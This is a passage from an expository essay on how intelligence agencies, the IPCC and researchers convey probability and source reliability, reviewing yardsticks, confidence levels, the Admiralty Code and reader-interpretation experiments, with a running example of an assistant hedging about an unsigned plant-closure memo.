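| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

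The scales agree fairly well at the ends but differ in the middle. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of closure at 43%. That is "unlikely" on the US scale, a "realistic possibility" on the British scale, and "chances about even" on Kent's chart. The British scale has no term for exactly 50%. It also leaves gaps between its ranges, so an analyst who estimates 22% has to round up or down. The US ranges touch, so a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely".

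"Realistic possibility" is the kind of phrase Kent wanted to abolish after 1951. The yardstick gives it a range, but readers who don't have the yardstick must guess what the phrase means, much as the State Department planners did. This can easily happen outside government. Defence Intelligence has used the yardstick's terms on Twitter in public assessments of the war in Ukraine, and published an explanation, *communicating probability*, for people who wondered what the terms meant.

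Even a reader who knows the range a term covers may be unable to act on it. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45% on the US scale and about 25% to 35% on the British one, and both ranges include chances above and below the job-seeker's 30% cutoff. The UK government prefers words because numbers may make judgments look too precise, but a writer can avoid that by giving a range. "Between 25% and 35%" is no more precise than "unlikely" on the British scale, and the reader does not have to look it up.

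The UK government also says that academic research informed its choice of terms and ranges, which match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. This should produce a better yardstick than a committee's preferences would. But readers still differ, and anyone whose understanding is far from the average will misread the terms unless they consult the yardstick.

The 2016 edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* used a scale with only five steps. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, now lists that edition as inactive. Analysts in allied countries constantly exchange reports, and a sentence copied from one country's report into another's can become separated from the scale that defines its terms.

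### The dispute over confidence levels

A likelihood term does not show how good the evidence behind it is. US analysts often convey that with a confidence level, a rating of high, moderate or low for the basis of a judgment. These ratings were fairly rare before 2000, and for a long time nobody defined them properly. In 2002, analysts wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction programmes, and their estimate gave confidence levels without explaining what they meant. In 2004, Congress called for checks on whether analysts properly express their uncertainty or confidence.

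The National Intelligence Council, which produces the joint estimates, then began to print definitions in them. In Marchio's reproduction, high confidence generally means that the information is of high quality, or that the nature of the issue allows a solid judgment. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but lacks the quality or corroboration for a higher rating. Low confidence means that the information is of questionable credibility or too fragmentary for a firm conclusion, or that there are serious concerns about the sources. A reader who learns only that confidence is low cannot tell whether the analyst has fragments and needs more of the same material, or has a suspect source and needs an independent one.

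Directive 203 therefore separately requires analysts to describe their sources. They should mention whatever affects a source's quality, such as its access to the facts, its motives, the age of the information and the chance of deliberate deception. ODNI also strongly encourages analysts to summarize the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together and to note which ones matter most to the main judgments. For the plant memo, an analyst would tell the job-seeker that the page is unsigned, that its author may have had no access to the owners' plans, and that a competitor would have a motive to fake it.

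The directive also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader could take "We have low confidence that the plant is likely to close" to mean that the plant will probably stay open, or that it will probably close but the evidence is thin. An analyst who follows the rule would write: "The plant is likely to close. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one unsigned page."

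The rule began in 2013, when Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director at ODNI, ordered separate statements of likelihood and confidence in the President's Daily Brief and the National Intelligence Council's reports. Senior officials had complained that combined statements were confusing. The 2015 directive extended the practice to all the agencies. According to a National Intelligence University paper written in 2019 and released by ODNI in 2024, the confusion continued, agencies still disagreed about the criteria for each confidence level, and most reports seemed to default to "moderate".

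The university's researchers think the problem is more fundamental than sentence structure, because the factors that determine a probability also determine the confidence in it. In an invented example, they find it plausible for analysts to say with moderate confidence that Sylvania "probably" will invade Freedonia tomorrow, but nonsensical to say with low confidence that it "almost certainly" will.

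The combination can make sense if confidence means the quality of the specific reports. Somebody who knows nothing about a particular plant, or has only a worthless memo about it, can still be almost certain that it will not close tomorrow, because plants hardly ever close on any given day. Under the National Intelligence Council's definition, however, analysts might well assign that judgment *high* confidence, because the nature of the issue makes it safe.

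The researchers are largely right if confidence means how far other reasonable opinions might lie from the analyst's number. Suppose an analyst reaches 97% by averaging every reasonable opinion, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. Opinions of 50% or lower can then have at most 6% of the weight, because any more would bring the average below 97% even if all the other opinions were at 100%. An analyst at 50% has no such limit, since half the weight could be on 0% and half on 100%. This kind of low confidence is therefore much harder to combine with an extreme probability than with a middling one.

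Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) propose splitting confidence into three parts: the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information. The last can matter a great deal for a decision. If the chance of closure is 33%, the job-seeker should try to delay answering until Friday if the owners will announce their plans then, but may as well decide today if no more news is coming. "Low confidence" does not distinguish between these situations. In an experiment with national security professionals, Friedman and Zeckhauser found that each of the three parts influenced the professionals' evaluations differently. This suggests that experienced readers can use the distinctions when a writer spells them out, and that a single rating omits information they would have used.

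The National Intelligence University's researchers did not settle on a solution. They set out four options and asked their readers to choose:

- **Reinforce** confidence levels, with clearer guidance that every agency has to follow.
- **Refine** the idea itself, which may have lost its rigour when analysts borrowed it from statistics.
- **Replace** the levels with some other way to convey uncertainty.
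- **Do nothing**.

For the first option, the researchers wanted any new guidance tested before it became final, with a real possibility that the agencies would reject it. That is good advice for every option except the last. Earlier revisions had mostly followed complaints, and the new wording then drew new complaints.

British intelligence analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They then explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the assessment and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. In its *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), named after the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the UK government also asks analysts to explain any probability words that aren't on its probability yardstick. The explanation of the uncertainty is probably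 more useful than the rating. For example, a job-seeker reading a memo about a plant can act on "we could not find out who wrote this page, and a call to the plant's union would help", whereas "low confidence" only gives them a vague worry.

Readers cannot tell from a likelihood or a confidence level how strong a piece of evidence is. An analyst could write "Closure is unlikely, and we have low confidence in this judgment" whether a memo had raised the chance from 20% to 33% or lowered it from 40% to 33%. Another part of Directive 203 comes closer to showing this, by requiring analysts to state whether a major judgment differs from earlier ones and to make clear how new information led to the change. An assistant could do the same by writing, "Before seeing this memo I would have put the chance of closure at 20%, and the memo raises it to about 33%." A reader can work out from those two numbers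 that the assistant gives the memo a likelihood ratio of about 2.

### What a standard proves about readers

A standard shows what an institution wants its writers to do, but they may not do it. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, found that the wording analysts choose for themselves varies widely and departs from the approved lists. A former US analyst writes in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage of thousands of assessments used the Directive 203 framework. This is one person's recollection, and it is unclear what counted as using the framework, because the analyst also says that colleagues often wrote "likely" and "unlikely", which are both on the approved list.

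The same writer wants to replace the seven bands with four, arguing partly that the current scale makes analysts judge probabilities in steps of five points. Only the outermost bands are that narrow, and "unlikely" and "likely" are each 25 points wide. Four bands would be easier to remember, but a single word would even more often cover chances both above and below a reader's cutoff. One of the proposed bands is "possible", for chances of 30% to 50%, but Kent wanted to keep that word for cases where nobody can estimate the odds.

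ODNI wants customers to receive the message the analyst intended, but the evaluations set up by the directive check the written products against the standards. Even perfect compliance would therefore reveal little about how readers understand them. A report can pass when every analyst has used "unlikely" correctly and half the customers have taken it to mean 10%. Finding such misreadings requires asking the customers, as Wintle and colleagues did for the seven bands in 2019. According to *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a later re-analysis of their data, they found less shared understanding than one would want where national security is at stake.

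A standard, if writers follow it, provides a record of what they meant, which can expose a misreading that all readers share. If a US analyst calls closure "unlikely" and three readers all put it at 10%, all three are too low, because the word stands for at least 20% in the directive. No comparable table exists for "this memo may not be reliable".

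## Studies of labels for sources and reports

The Admiralty Code is the closest thing to such a table. British naval intelligence developed it during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. Its labels apply to a single incoming report, as the assistant's sentence does, whereas the probability terms in Directive 203 apply to an analyst's conclusions. Since the 1960s, a few researchers have studied how people assign these labels and how readers interpret them. Most of the experiments are small, but they are the most direct evidence available on words for expressing doubt about a supplied item.

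### How the code works

An officer who receives a report gives it a letter for source reliability and a number for information credibility. For example, a probably true report from a fairly reliable source is rated C2. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) tested the US Army's version on 37 captains. The table shows the Army's wording for each label and the average probability that the captains gave to a report carrying only that label.

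| Letter | Source reliability | Average | Number | Information credibility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | completely reliable | 86% | 1 | confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B | usually reliable | 73% | 2 | probably true | 79% |
| C | fairly reliable | 57% | 3 | possibly true | 61% |
| D | not usually reliable | 36% | 4 | doubtfully true | 38% |
| E | unreliable | 18% | 5 | improbable | 21% |
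| F | reliability cannot be judged | not asked | 6 | truth cannot be judged | not asked |

The rules require officers to judge the source's reliability (the letter) independently of the report's credibility (the number). A trusted agent whose latest report contradicts all the other evidence would get an A5. A known liar whose story several other people have confirmed would get an E1.

F and 6 mean that the officer has no basis for a grade, because the source is new or because there is nothing to compare the information with. The unsigned memo about the plant would get an F. The encyclopedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability* quotes a later Army manual, whose definition of F includes the words "may or may not be reliable". E is a worse grade and requires a history of invalid information. By these definitions, an assistant that says "This memo may not be reliable" has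 given the memo an F, but a job-seeker could easily take this to mean a D or an E.

The top grade on the number scale, "confirmed by other sources", describes corroboration, while the four grades below it describe how likely the report is to be true. Samet asked what an officer should do when a few sources agree on something highly improbable. Similarly, if the job-seeker found two forum posts that repeated the memo, a careless grader would call the closure confirmed.

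### How officers assign the grades

In practice, officers seldom keep the two ratings apart. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968), whose results Samet summarizes, collected ratings from an Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had been rated. Of the ratings officers gave, 87% had a letter and a number in matching positions on their scales (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% were B2.

Matching grades are sometimes reasonable. If an officer knows nothing about a report except who sent it, the source's track record is the best guide to whether the report is true. But the number then repeats the letter, and a reader who sees B2 can't tell whether the officer checked the report against other evidence or based the number only on the source.

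Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, suggest that B2 may also be the safest grade to give, because it makes a report sound valuable without making the officer sound overconfident or uncritical. They argue that methods like this code mask subjective judgment when they should guide it. The field exercise fits that description fairly well. When three-quarters of all grades are the same, they do little to show a reader which reports deserve doubt.

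The credibility number seems to be much harder to assign than the reliability letter. In a follow-up study by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course gave ratings that differed from the school's about one time in seven for reliability but about half the time for credibility. A flow chart of simple questions did not improve their ratings.

### How the captains read the labels

The 37 captains in Samet's study were finishing a career course for military intelligence officers, and 21 of them had used the code before. They did the main tasks twice, two weeks apart, and could consult the Army's definitions. Samet excluded another 12 officers because some of their answers were incoherent, so the results may overstate how clear the code is.

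The captains put "doubtfully true" at 38% on average, close to the Dutch survey's average for "doubtful" and within Kent's range for the word. But individual answers ranged from 15% to 65%. "Not usually reliable" averaged 36%, with answers from 15% to 70%. If the memo claimed only that the plant would close, the same label would have led some captains to advise the job-seeker to refuse the job and others to advise taking it. On the credibility scale, the captains disagreed least about "confirmed by other sources" (standard deviation 9 points) and most about "doubtfully true" and "improbable" (16 points each).

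The captains saw all five labels of a scale on one sheet, so a lack of alternatives to compare each label with can't explain the spread. They still agreed well about order, as readers of ordinary hedges do. Samet ranked the 25 combinations from A1 to E5 by the probabilities each captain gave, and the average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89.

Each captain also made 100 choices between pairs of reports. In one example, a report graded A3 names camp X as the target of an attack, a report graded C1 names camp Y, and the captain must say which attack is more likely. Kelly and colleagues report that in about a third of cases, the choice went against the percentages the same captain gave the two codes, or the captain gave both codes the same percentage.

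In another task, Samet asked the captains to imagine that a computer fault had deleted one of the two ratings, and to estimate how likely each of the six possible grades was for the missing rating. Ten captains gave every grade the same chance, as people should if they take the independence rule literally. The other 27 expected the missing rating to match the one they could see.

Those 27 also took F, which means that a source's reliability cannot be judged, as a bad sign. Told only that a source was rated F, they gave about a 40% chance that the report was rated "doubtfully true" or "improbable", and only a 20% chance that it was rated "probably true" or "confirmed by other sources". The code separates "we cannot tell" from "bad", but most of these readers leaned towards "bad". However, they were predicting another officer's grade, and officers may well grade reports from unknown sources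 harshly. If ordinary readers lean the same way, an assistant that says it cannot tell who wrote the memo will lead some of them to think that the memo is false.

### A reliable source with an improbable report

Suppose a plant manager with an excellent record reports that the plant will close, while everything else the job-seeker has heard suggests that it will stay open. This report would be labeled A5. Samet's captains gave an A5 report a 38% chance of being true, on average. They had given A alone 86% and 5 alone 21%, so their answer was about a quarter of the way from the figure for 5 to the figure for A. An E1 report, which has the opposite conflict, averaged 75%, again much closer to the figure for its number (93%) than to the figure for its letter (18%).

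Across all combinations, a one-step drop in credibility lowered the captains' estimates by about 15 points, and a one-step drop in reliability lowered them by about 7. In the paired choices, they chose the report with the better credibility grade 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. All but two said they would want credibility if they could have only one rating.

Whether 38% is a good answer for the A5 report depends on whether the officer who graded it included the manager's record in the 5. If so, the reader should stay at 21% and treat the A as background. If the officer left the record out, as the independence rule seems to require, the reader still has to add it. By Bayes' rule, a source who is right 86% of the time multiplies the odds by 86/14, or about 6, which raises 21% to 62%. With a cutoff of 30%, the job-seeker should take the job at 21% and refuse it at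 62%. The code does not specify which reading is right. The captains' average of 38% might be a compromise between the two, or some captains might have favoured one reading and some the other.

Later studies cast some doubt on whether credibility counts for more. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) found no sign that it does when a small group of analysts judged the accuracy of information. Kelly and colleagues then showed codes with no report attached to 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public, who rated each code from 0 to 100 on several qualities. The analysts considered E1 information somewhat more accurate than A5 information, but the difference was small. The public showed no such difference, and neither group showed one for milder conflicts such as C1 against A3. The researchers suggest that Samet's captains may have given credibility more weight because they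 were judging a plausible piece of intelligence about an attack rather than a code by itself.

The results were different for the word "trustworthy". The analysts rated A5 as more trustworthy than E1 and also favoured the better source in both milder conflicts. The public favoured the better source in two of the three comparisons. Participants were rating how trustworthy the *information* was, so the word itself seems to have turned their attention to the source. If an assistant calls a memo's contents "untrustworthy", readers will probably think it is criticizing whoever wrote the memo. If the assistant doubts the closure date, "probably wrong about June" is safer.

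In the same experiments, the researchers asked people how likely they would be to use the information. Accuracy ratings predicted the answers of both analysts and the public for every code the researchers checked. Trustworthiness ratings improved the prediction only for the public, and only when both grades were low. A word that makes readers think less of a source may therefore influence what they do less than its tone suggests.

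### Do conflicting grades confuse readers?

Mandel and colleagues also reported that conflicting grades make people less consistent. When analysts judged the same code twice, they seemed to change their answers more for a code such as A5 than for A1 or E5. This is plausible, since a reader with two conflicting cues might rely on one the first time and the other the second time.

However, the formula that measured these changes tended to give larger errors for answers near the middle of the scale. Matching codes such as A1 and E5 get the most extreme answers, which gave them an advantage unrelated to conflict. Kelly and colleagues devised a scoring rule that instead penalizes extreme answers slightly more. Under this rule, the mildly mismatched codes, such as A3, had the lowest error in both of their experiments and in the 2023 data. Among their analysts, the perfectly matched codes had the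 highest error.

This result removes most of the support for the earlier explanation, but it does not establish the opposite, because the new rule is also biased. A fairer comparison uses codes that all get answers near the middle. In the 2023 data, the average error was 0.16 for C3, where the grades match, and 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, where they conflict. Only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. Conflict may make readings a little less stable, but the evidence is too weak to justify hiding the conflict from readers. An assistant that says "the manager is usually right, but this report contradicts everything else" has little reason to fear that readers will find the combination harder to interpret than a simple verdict.

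### Discounting a report from a weak source

Readers who know exactly how reliable a source is may still not know how to use the figure. *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference* (Johnson, 1974) describes an Army experiment in which 22 soldiers were given problems about two urns. In some problems, one urn held 95 red balls and 5 blue, and the other held the reverse. An agent who had seen a ball from one of the urns reported its colour. An agent with 60% reliability told the truth 60% of the time and otherwise named the wrong colour. The soldiers then gave the odds in favour of the more likely urn.

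A truthful report of a red ball has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19, in favour of the mostly red urn. If the agent is 60% reliable, the ratio falls to 1.4, because the chance of a "red" report is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.59 when the ball comes from the mostly red urn and 0.41 when it comes from the other.

Of the 21 soldiers whose answers Johnson analysed, 20 said they had multiplied the odds by the agent's reliability. For this report, that rule gives 19 × 0.6, or about 11. The rule leaves out the chance that the agent saw a blue ball and lied. It would give odds of 9.5 even if the agent lied half the time, which would make the reports worthless. The soldiers' answers had an average correlation of 0.80 with a version of this rule and 0.31 with Bayes' rule. The soldiers were generally too cautious when the agent was perfectly reliable, and this caution offset some of the rule's error,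 but at 60% reliability their odds were still mostly too high.

The same mistake would matter in the plant example. Proof that management had decided on closure would have a likelihood ratio of 8. If the memo's author is right about such decisions only 60% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.3, and the chance of closure rises from 20% to 25%. A reader who mistakenly multiplies 8 by 0.6 gets a ratio of 4.8 and a chance of 55%. Even a precise statement like "This source is right 60% of the time" could therefore leave the job-seeker far too worried. It would be safer for the assistant to do the arithmetic and give the chance of closure.

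People may also give weight to reports they consider no better than a coin flip. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates to decide whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check and reports from two informants, graded A1, C3 or F3. Some participants used the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a CIA technique in which the analyst rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis. In that group, reports that a participant considered 50% likely to be correct still counted in favour of the informant's claim, with about 30% of the weight of reports the participant considered certain. At that rate, three such reports would roughly cancel out one that was considered certain. The other participants gave no consistency ratings, so the technique itself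 may have caused the problem.

Karvetski and Mandel also cite unpublished figures from 82 intelligence experts, who on average gave an A1 report a 93% chance of being true, a C3 report 61% and an F3 report 53%. F3 means that the report is "possibly true" and that nobody can judge its source. A figure of 53% is nearly neutral in the graffiti cases, which have only two possible answers, but not in the case of the plant. Moving from 20% to 53% there takes a likelihood ratio of about 4.5, which is more than the memo would deserve if its source were known to be right 80% of the time. A reader who treats "nobody can tell" as fifty-fifty can therefore give a report from an unjudged source more weight than one from a source known to be good.

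### One probability instead of two ratings

Samet concluded that the Army should replace the two ratings with a single probability that the report is true, based on everything the officer knows, including the source's record. The Army would still track each source's reliability, but mainly for its own use in managing the collection of information. Of the captains, 21 favoured a single scale and 16 opposed it. When asked about its format, 18 wanted words and numbers together, 11 wanted only numbers and 8 wanted only words.

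There is a good case for replacing the two ratings with a single probability. Credibility already dominated the captains' reading of them, and 24 of the 37 captains did not think they could judge source and report independently. A single probability would remove the uncertainty about whether the 5 in A5 takes account of the A. An agency could also check whether reports rated at 30% were true about 30% of the time. Samet expected it to be very hard to get officers to reach that standard. He assumed, without testing it, that readers would mostly agree on what a number means.

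But a single probability doesn't show the reason for the doubt. In Samet's results, an A5 report averaged 38% and an E3 report 40%, so a reader who saw only those numbers would treat the two reports alike. The obvious next step with an A5 is to ask the trusted source how they know, while with an E3 it is to find a better source. The job-seeker could take either step, but couldn't tell from "about 40%" which one was needed.

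A single probability also doesn't show how much the report changed the estimate. Suppose the chance of closure was 20% beforehand, and two independent memos each have a likelihood ratio of 2. An officer who rates the memos separately will give each a 33% chance of being true. Together they raise the chance of closure to 50%, but a reader who sees two reports at 33% will probably conclude that closure is fairly unlikely, or even less likely than one such report would suggest. Anyone who has to combine reports needs to know how much each one should change their estimate, and neither Samet's probability nor the Admiralty Code provides that.

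Kelly and colleagues mention a grid by Icard that keeps the two dimensions but describes them better. It classes the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false, and describes each of the nine combinations. A false report from an honest source is presumably a mistake, while one from a dishonest source may well be a lie, and knowing this is more useful than a pair of grades. Irwin and Mandel would replace all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines that suit the context. For a single memo and a single reader, the simplest solution is probably a probability with a sentence of explanation, much like the description of sources that Directive 203 requires.

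### From coded labels to sentences

An assistant's reply is probably harder to interpret than an Admiralty grade. The captains knew that D described the source and 4 described the report, whereas readers of "This memo may not be reliable" have to guess whether the doubt is about the memo's source or its content. The captains also had a manual, some training and a fixed set of labels. Even so, they averaged only 64% on a short quiz about the wording of the grades before reviewing that wording, and the probabilities they assigned to the same label differed by up to 55 percentage points. There is little reason to expect closer agreement among people who read the memo sentence in a chat window.

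Samet's averages also have the same limitation as the surveys of hedges, because he did not tell the captains how likely an attack was before the warning. On average, the captains put the chance of an attack at 18% if the warning came from an unreliable source, but without a starting probability for comparison, that figure does not show whether "unreliable" makes readers discount a report, ignore it or believe the opposite.

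Samet also left F and 6 out of the probability tasks, reasoning that no number could apply to them, so the captains never gave a probability for the label closest to "may not be reliable".

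## Experiments with translation keys and numbers

Several experiments since 2009 have tested whether defining a word makes readers agree on what it means. Researchers give people sentences from official reports or invented forecasts, ask what probability the writers had in mind, and compare the answers with the official translation key. They have found fairly consistently that a key readers have to look up barely helps, while a range of numbers printed beside the word helps a good deal.

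### The climate panel's terms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has a key that defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the probability the authors intended, and the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant. Some participants saw only the words. Others could also click a button to open the key. The rest saw a range beside each word, either the official range or a narrower one inside it.

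Readers' estimates differed greatly from the key. A quarter of readers put "very likely" below 70%. Among people who saw no numbers in the text, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", so adding "very" apparently did not change the typical reader's estimate. Access to the key made only a small difference. Printing a range in the text reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

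Readers still made large errors when the sentence gave the range. The median for "very unlikely" was 17%, although the stated range was below 10%. The wording of the sentences may have caused some of this error. To use each term equally often, the researchers rewrote four of the panel's sentences, which turned three of the six containing "unlikely" or "very unlikely" into double negatives. In one, it is unlikely that future tropical cyclones will *not* become more intense. A reader who misses the "not" will give a high number, however well they understand "unlikely".

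Budescu and others then ran a similar study in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 responses. According to Budescu's 2016 summary, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, readers in every sample took the terms to mean something closer to 50% than the panel intended. Some of this is inevitable, because someone who misreads "above 90%" can only be wrong in one direction. But the errors were large. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

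When people had the key but no numbers in the text, only 16% of their estimates for "very unlikely" and 19% for "very likely" fell in the official range. Printing the ranges beside the words raised these figures to 32% and 37%. For "unlikely" and "likely", the share rose from just under 40% to between 43% and 48%. The ranges also made readings more similar across languages. That is useful for an international body, since *Lost in translation?* reports that Chinese readers' estimates differed more from the panel's key than British readers' did, and varied more.

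Asking a different question can reverse the error. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025) describes an experiment in which people saw a graph of projected sea-level rise and chose a rise that was "unlikely". Most chose one outside the range the climate models had projected, although the panel's definition of "unlikely" allows a chance of up to 33%. People may therefore give "unlikely" a fairly moderate number but use it for outcomes that the evidence almost rules out.

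### Four ways to show a key

US intelligence analysts use ranges that are easier to understand than the IPCC's because they barely overlap. In *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested four of the terms in Directive 203 ("very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely") on 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Each person read eight statements from US intelligence reports, two for each term, and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the writers meant.

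The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four formats: the word alone, a link to the key, a pop-up that showed the range when the reader moved the mouse over the word, or the range in brackets after the word. They measured agreement mainly by how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. If the reader's range runs from $L_1$ to $U_1$ and the official range from $L_2$ to $U_2$, then

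$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\min(U_1, U_2) - \max(L_1, L_2)}{\max(U_1, U_2) - \min(L_1, L_2)}$$

For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5–20%. If a reader answers 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 points and together span 19, so the overlap is 53%. Ranges that don't touch get a negative score. A reader who thinks "unlikely" (officially 20–45%) means 60–80% scores −25%.

| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
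|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the key | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Brackets produced by far the highest overlap overall, and the highest for each of the four terms. One reason is that many people ignored the other aids. Only 47% of those with a link clicked it, and those who did looked at the key for an average of two statements out of eight. Slightly fewer than half of those with the pop-up reported using it, even though the instructions mentioned it. Among people who used the aids at least once, the overlap was 44% for the link and 49% for the pop-up, still well below the result for brackets.

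The overlap score penalises readers whose range is narrower than the official one. A reader who answers 25–35% for "unlikely" has understood the term but scores only 40%. Mandel and Irwin re-analysed the data with a score that measures how much of the *reader's* range falls inside the official one, which gives this reader 100%. Agreement was higher in every format, but the advantage of brackets remained.

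A bigger limitation is that people in the brackets group could copy the answer from the page. The experiment shows that readers notice a printed range and mostly accept it as the writer's meaning, but not that they would use it to make decisions. Even so, 18% of the best estimates in this group were outside the range printed beside the word.

### Building a key from readers' own usage

Another approach is to change the key to fit the readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), built new keys from people's own interpretations. For the climate terms, they used answers from more than 300 Americans in the multi-country study:

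1. Each person gives the lowest, best and highest percentage for a phrase on its own, with no sentence around it.
2. These three numbers become a membership function, like those of Wallsten and colleagues. Suppose somebody gives 10%, 25% and 40% for "unlikely". In a simple triangular version, the grade is 1 at 25%, falls to 0.5 at 17.5%, and reaches 0 at 10% and 40%.
3. The researchers average everybody's grades to get one curve for each phrase.
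4. The boundary between two neighbouring phrases is the point where their curves cross. Below it the lower phrase fits better on average, and above it the higher phrase does.
5. The researchers test the resulting key on different people.

Rapoport and colleagues considered an average curve meaningless as a description of what anybody understands. Ho and colleagues use it more modestly, to place a boundary where it will misclassify relatively few answers. They also tried a simpler method that uses only the best estimates and puts the boundary where the distributions for two phrases cross.

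The key built from the curves defined "very unlikely" as 0–15%, "unlikely" as 15–40%, "likely" as 40–75% and "very likely" as 75–100%. Among British readers of the IPCC sentences, 50% of best estimates fell inside the new ranges, compared with 27% inside the panel's ranges. Among Australians, the figures were 45% and 25%. The new key matched more of the estimates even though these readers had access to the panel's key and had never seen the new one.

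Part of this gain comes from wider ranges at the ends of the scale, which include more answers but are less informative. "Very likely" now covers 25 percentage points instead of 10. The new key also has no phrase for the middle of the scale, so a writer who puts the chance of a plant closing at 42% would have to call closure "likely", which most readers would object to if they knew the estimate.

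Ho and colleagues also built a key for intelligence work. They had 34 Canadian analysts rate how well each of 11 percentages, from 0% to 100%, could stand in for each of eight phrases. They then tested the key on 27 British analysts. On average, 79% of the British judgments agreed with it, compared with 53% for the US key and 56% for the British key of the time. The samples were small, but the British key is hard to defend when the US key fitted British analysts' usage better for most phrases.

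The same data suggest that a key can't be based entirely on how readers already use the phrases. For the Canadians, the best-fitting percentage averaged 83% for "very likely" and 84% for "almost certainly", but Directive 203 puts the boundary between these phrases at 95%. If the difference between 85% and 98% matters, a writer has to give the number.

A better-fitting key also leaves readers who don't consult it as far apart as before.

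### Words, numbers or both

If a range beside the word helps so much, the word may be unnecessary. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested this with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Participants first saw NATO's five-step key, in which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. They then read an invented intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave the chance that half of them would survive, or that half would die, as a word, a range, or a word followed by a range.

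When the forecast used only a word, 40% of best estimates fell in NATO's range. When it gave the range, with or without the word, 69% did. On two other measures of agreement, numbers also helped, and adding the word to the number again made no detectable difference.

Including percentages in the key made very little difference. Some people in the word-only group saw a key that listed the five terms in order without percentages. Their best estimates agreed with NATO's ranges about as well as those of people who had just seen the percentages. Readers' own ranges overlapped slightly more with NATO's when the key included percentages (40% against 33%).

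The word-only group did badly. Its median estimate was about 50% for both "unlikely" and "likely", and 37% of the group answered between 49% and 51%, compared with 6% of those who saw only a range. About one person in nine in the word-only group answered 50% and gave no range around it. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people, who were no less numerate than the rest, can't translate such words into numbers at all.

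Some of the 50s may simply be misreadings. The forecast was about *half* of the civilians, so a hurried reader could easily have given the share of people instead of the probability. A printed range would have prevented that mistake, which would make numbers look more helpful than they usually are. But numbers still had an advantage when Mandel and Irwin left out everyone who answered around 50%, and Wintle and colleagues found a similar advantage with different sentences.

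Mandel and Irwin conclude that organizations should drop probability words. One of their reasons is that a range in brackets, as in "Unlikely (20–45%)", defines the word but looks like the writer's own range for the event. An analyst who is fairly sure that the chance of closure is about 33% would seem to know much less than they do.

Budescu and colleagues would keep the words and let writers narrow the range when the evidence allows, for example "unlikely (30–35%)". In their 2009 experiment, printing a narrower range beside "very likely" cut the typical width of readers' own ranges from 23 points to 11, which suggests that readers would notice. For a single reply to one reader, either solution is better than the standard definition. Adding words to numbers was mostly harmless in these experiments, although Mandel and Irwin cite a study of cancer treatment in which it made people overestimate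 the risks more.

### The case against numbers

Writers seldom express uncertainty in numbers when they have a choice. Dhami cites an analysis of 379 declassified US intelligence estimates from 1964 to 1994, of which only 4% did so. According to Mandel and Irwin, 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts in a sample of tweets from the US National Weather Service used words. Canadian intelligence analysts gave three reasons for avoiding numbers: they found probabilities hard to calculate for one-off events, feared that numbers would look falsely precise, and worried that managers would use the numbers to score them.

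Replacing "unlikely" with "31.7%" could imply false precision, but a range mostly avoids this problem. The difficulty of calculating a probability is a weaker objection to using numbers, because an analyst who chooses "unlikely" over "very unlikely" has already made a rough estimate that they could share.

Analysts dislike being scored, but it is useful to everyone who relies on their forecasts. Writers can also get used to numbers. Wintle and colleagues recount that Barnes promoted numbers in a Canadian intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011, in forms such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first, particularly over percentages, but later accepted the practice and paid more attention to their judgments. Barnes was describing a practice he had promoted in his own unit, so his account is better evidence that the change is possible than that it would be easy elsewhere.

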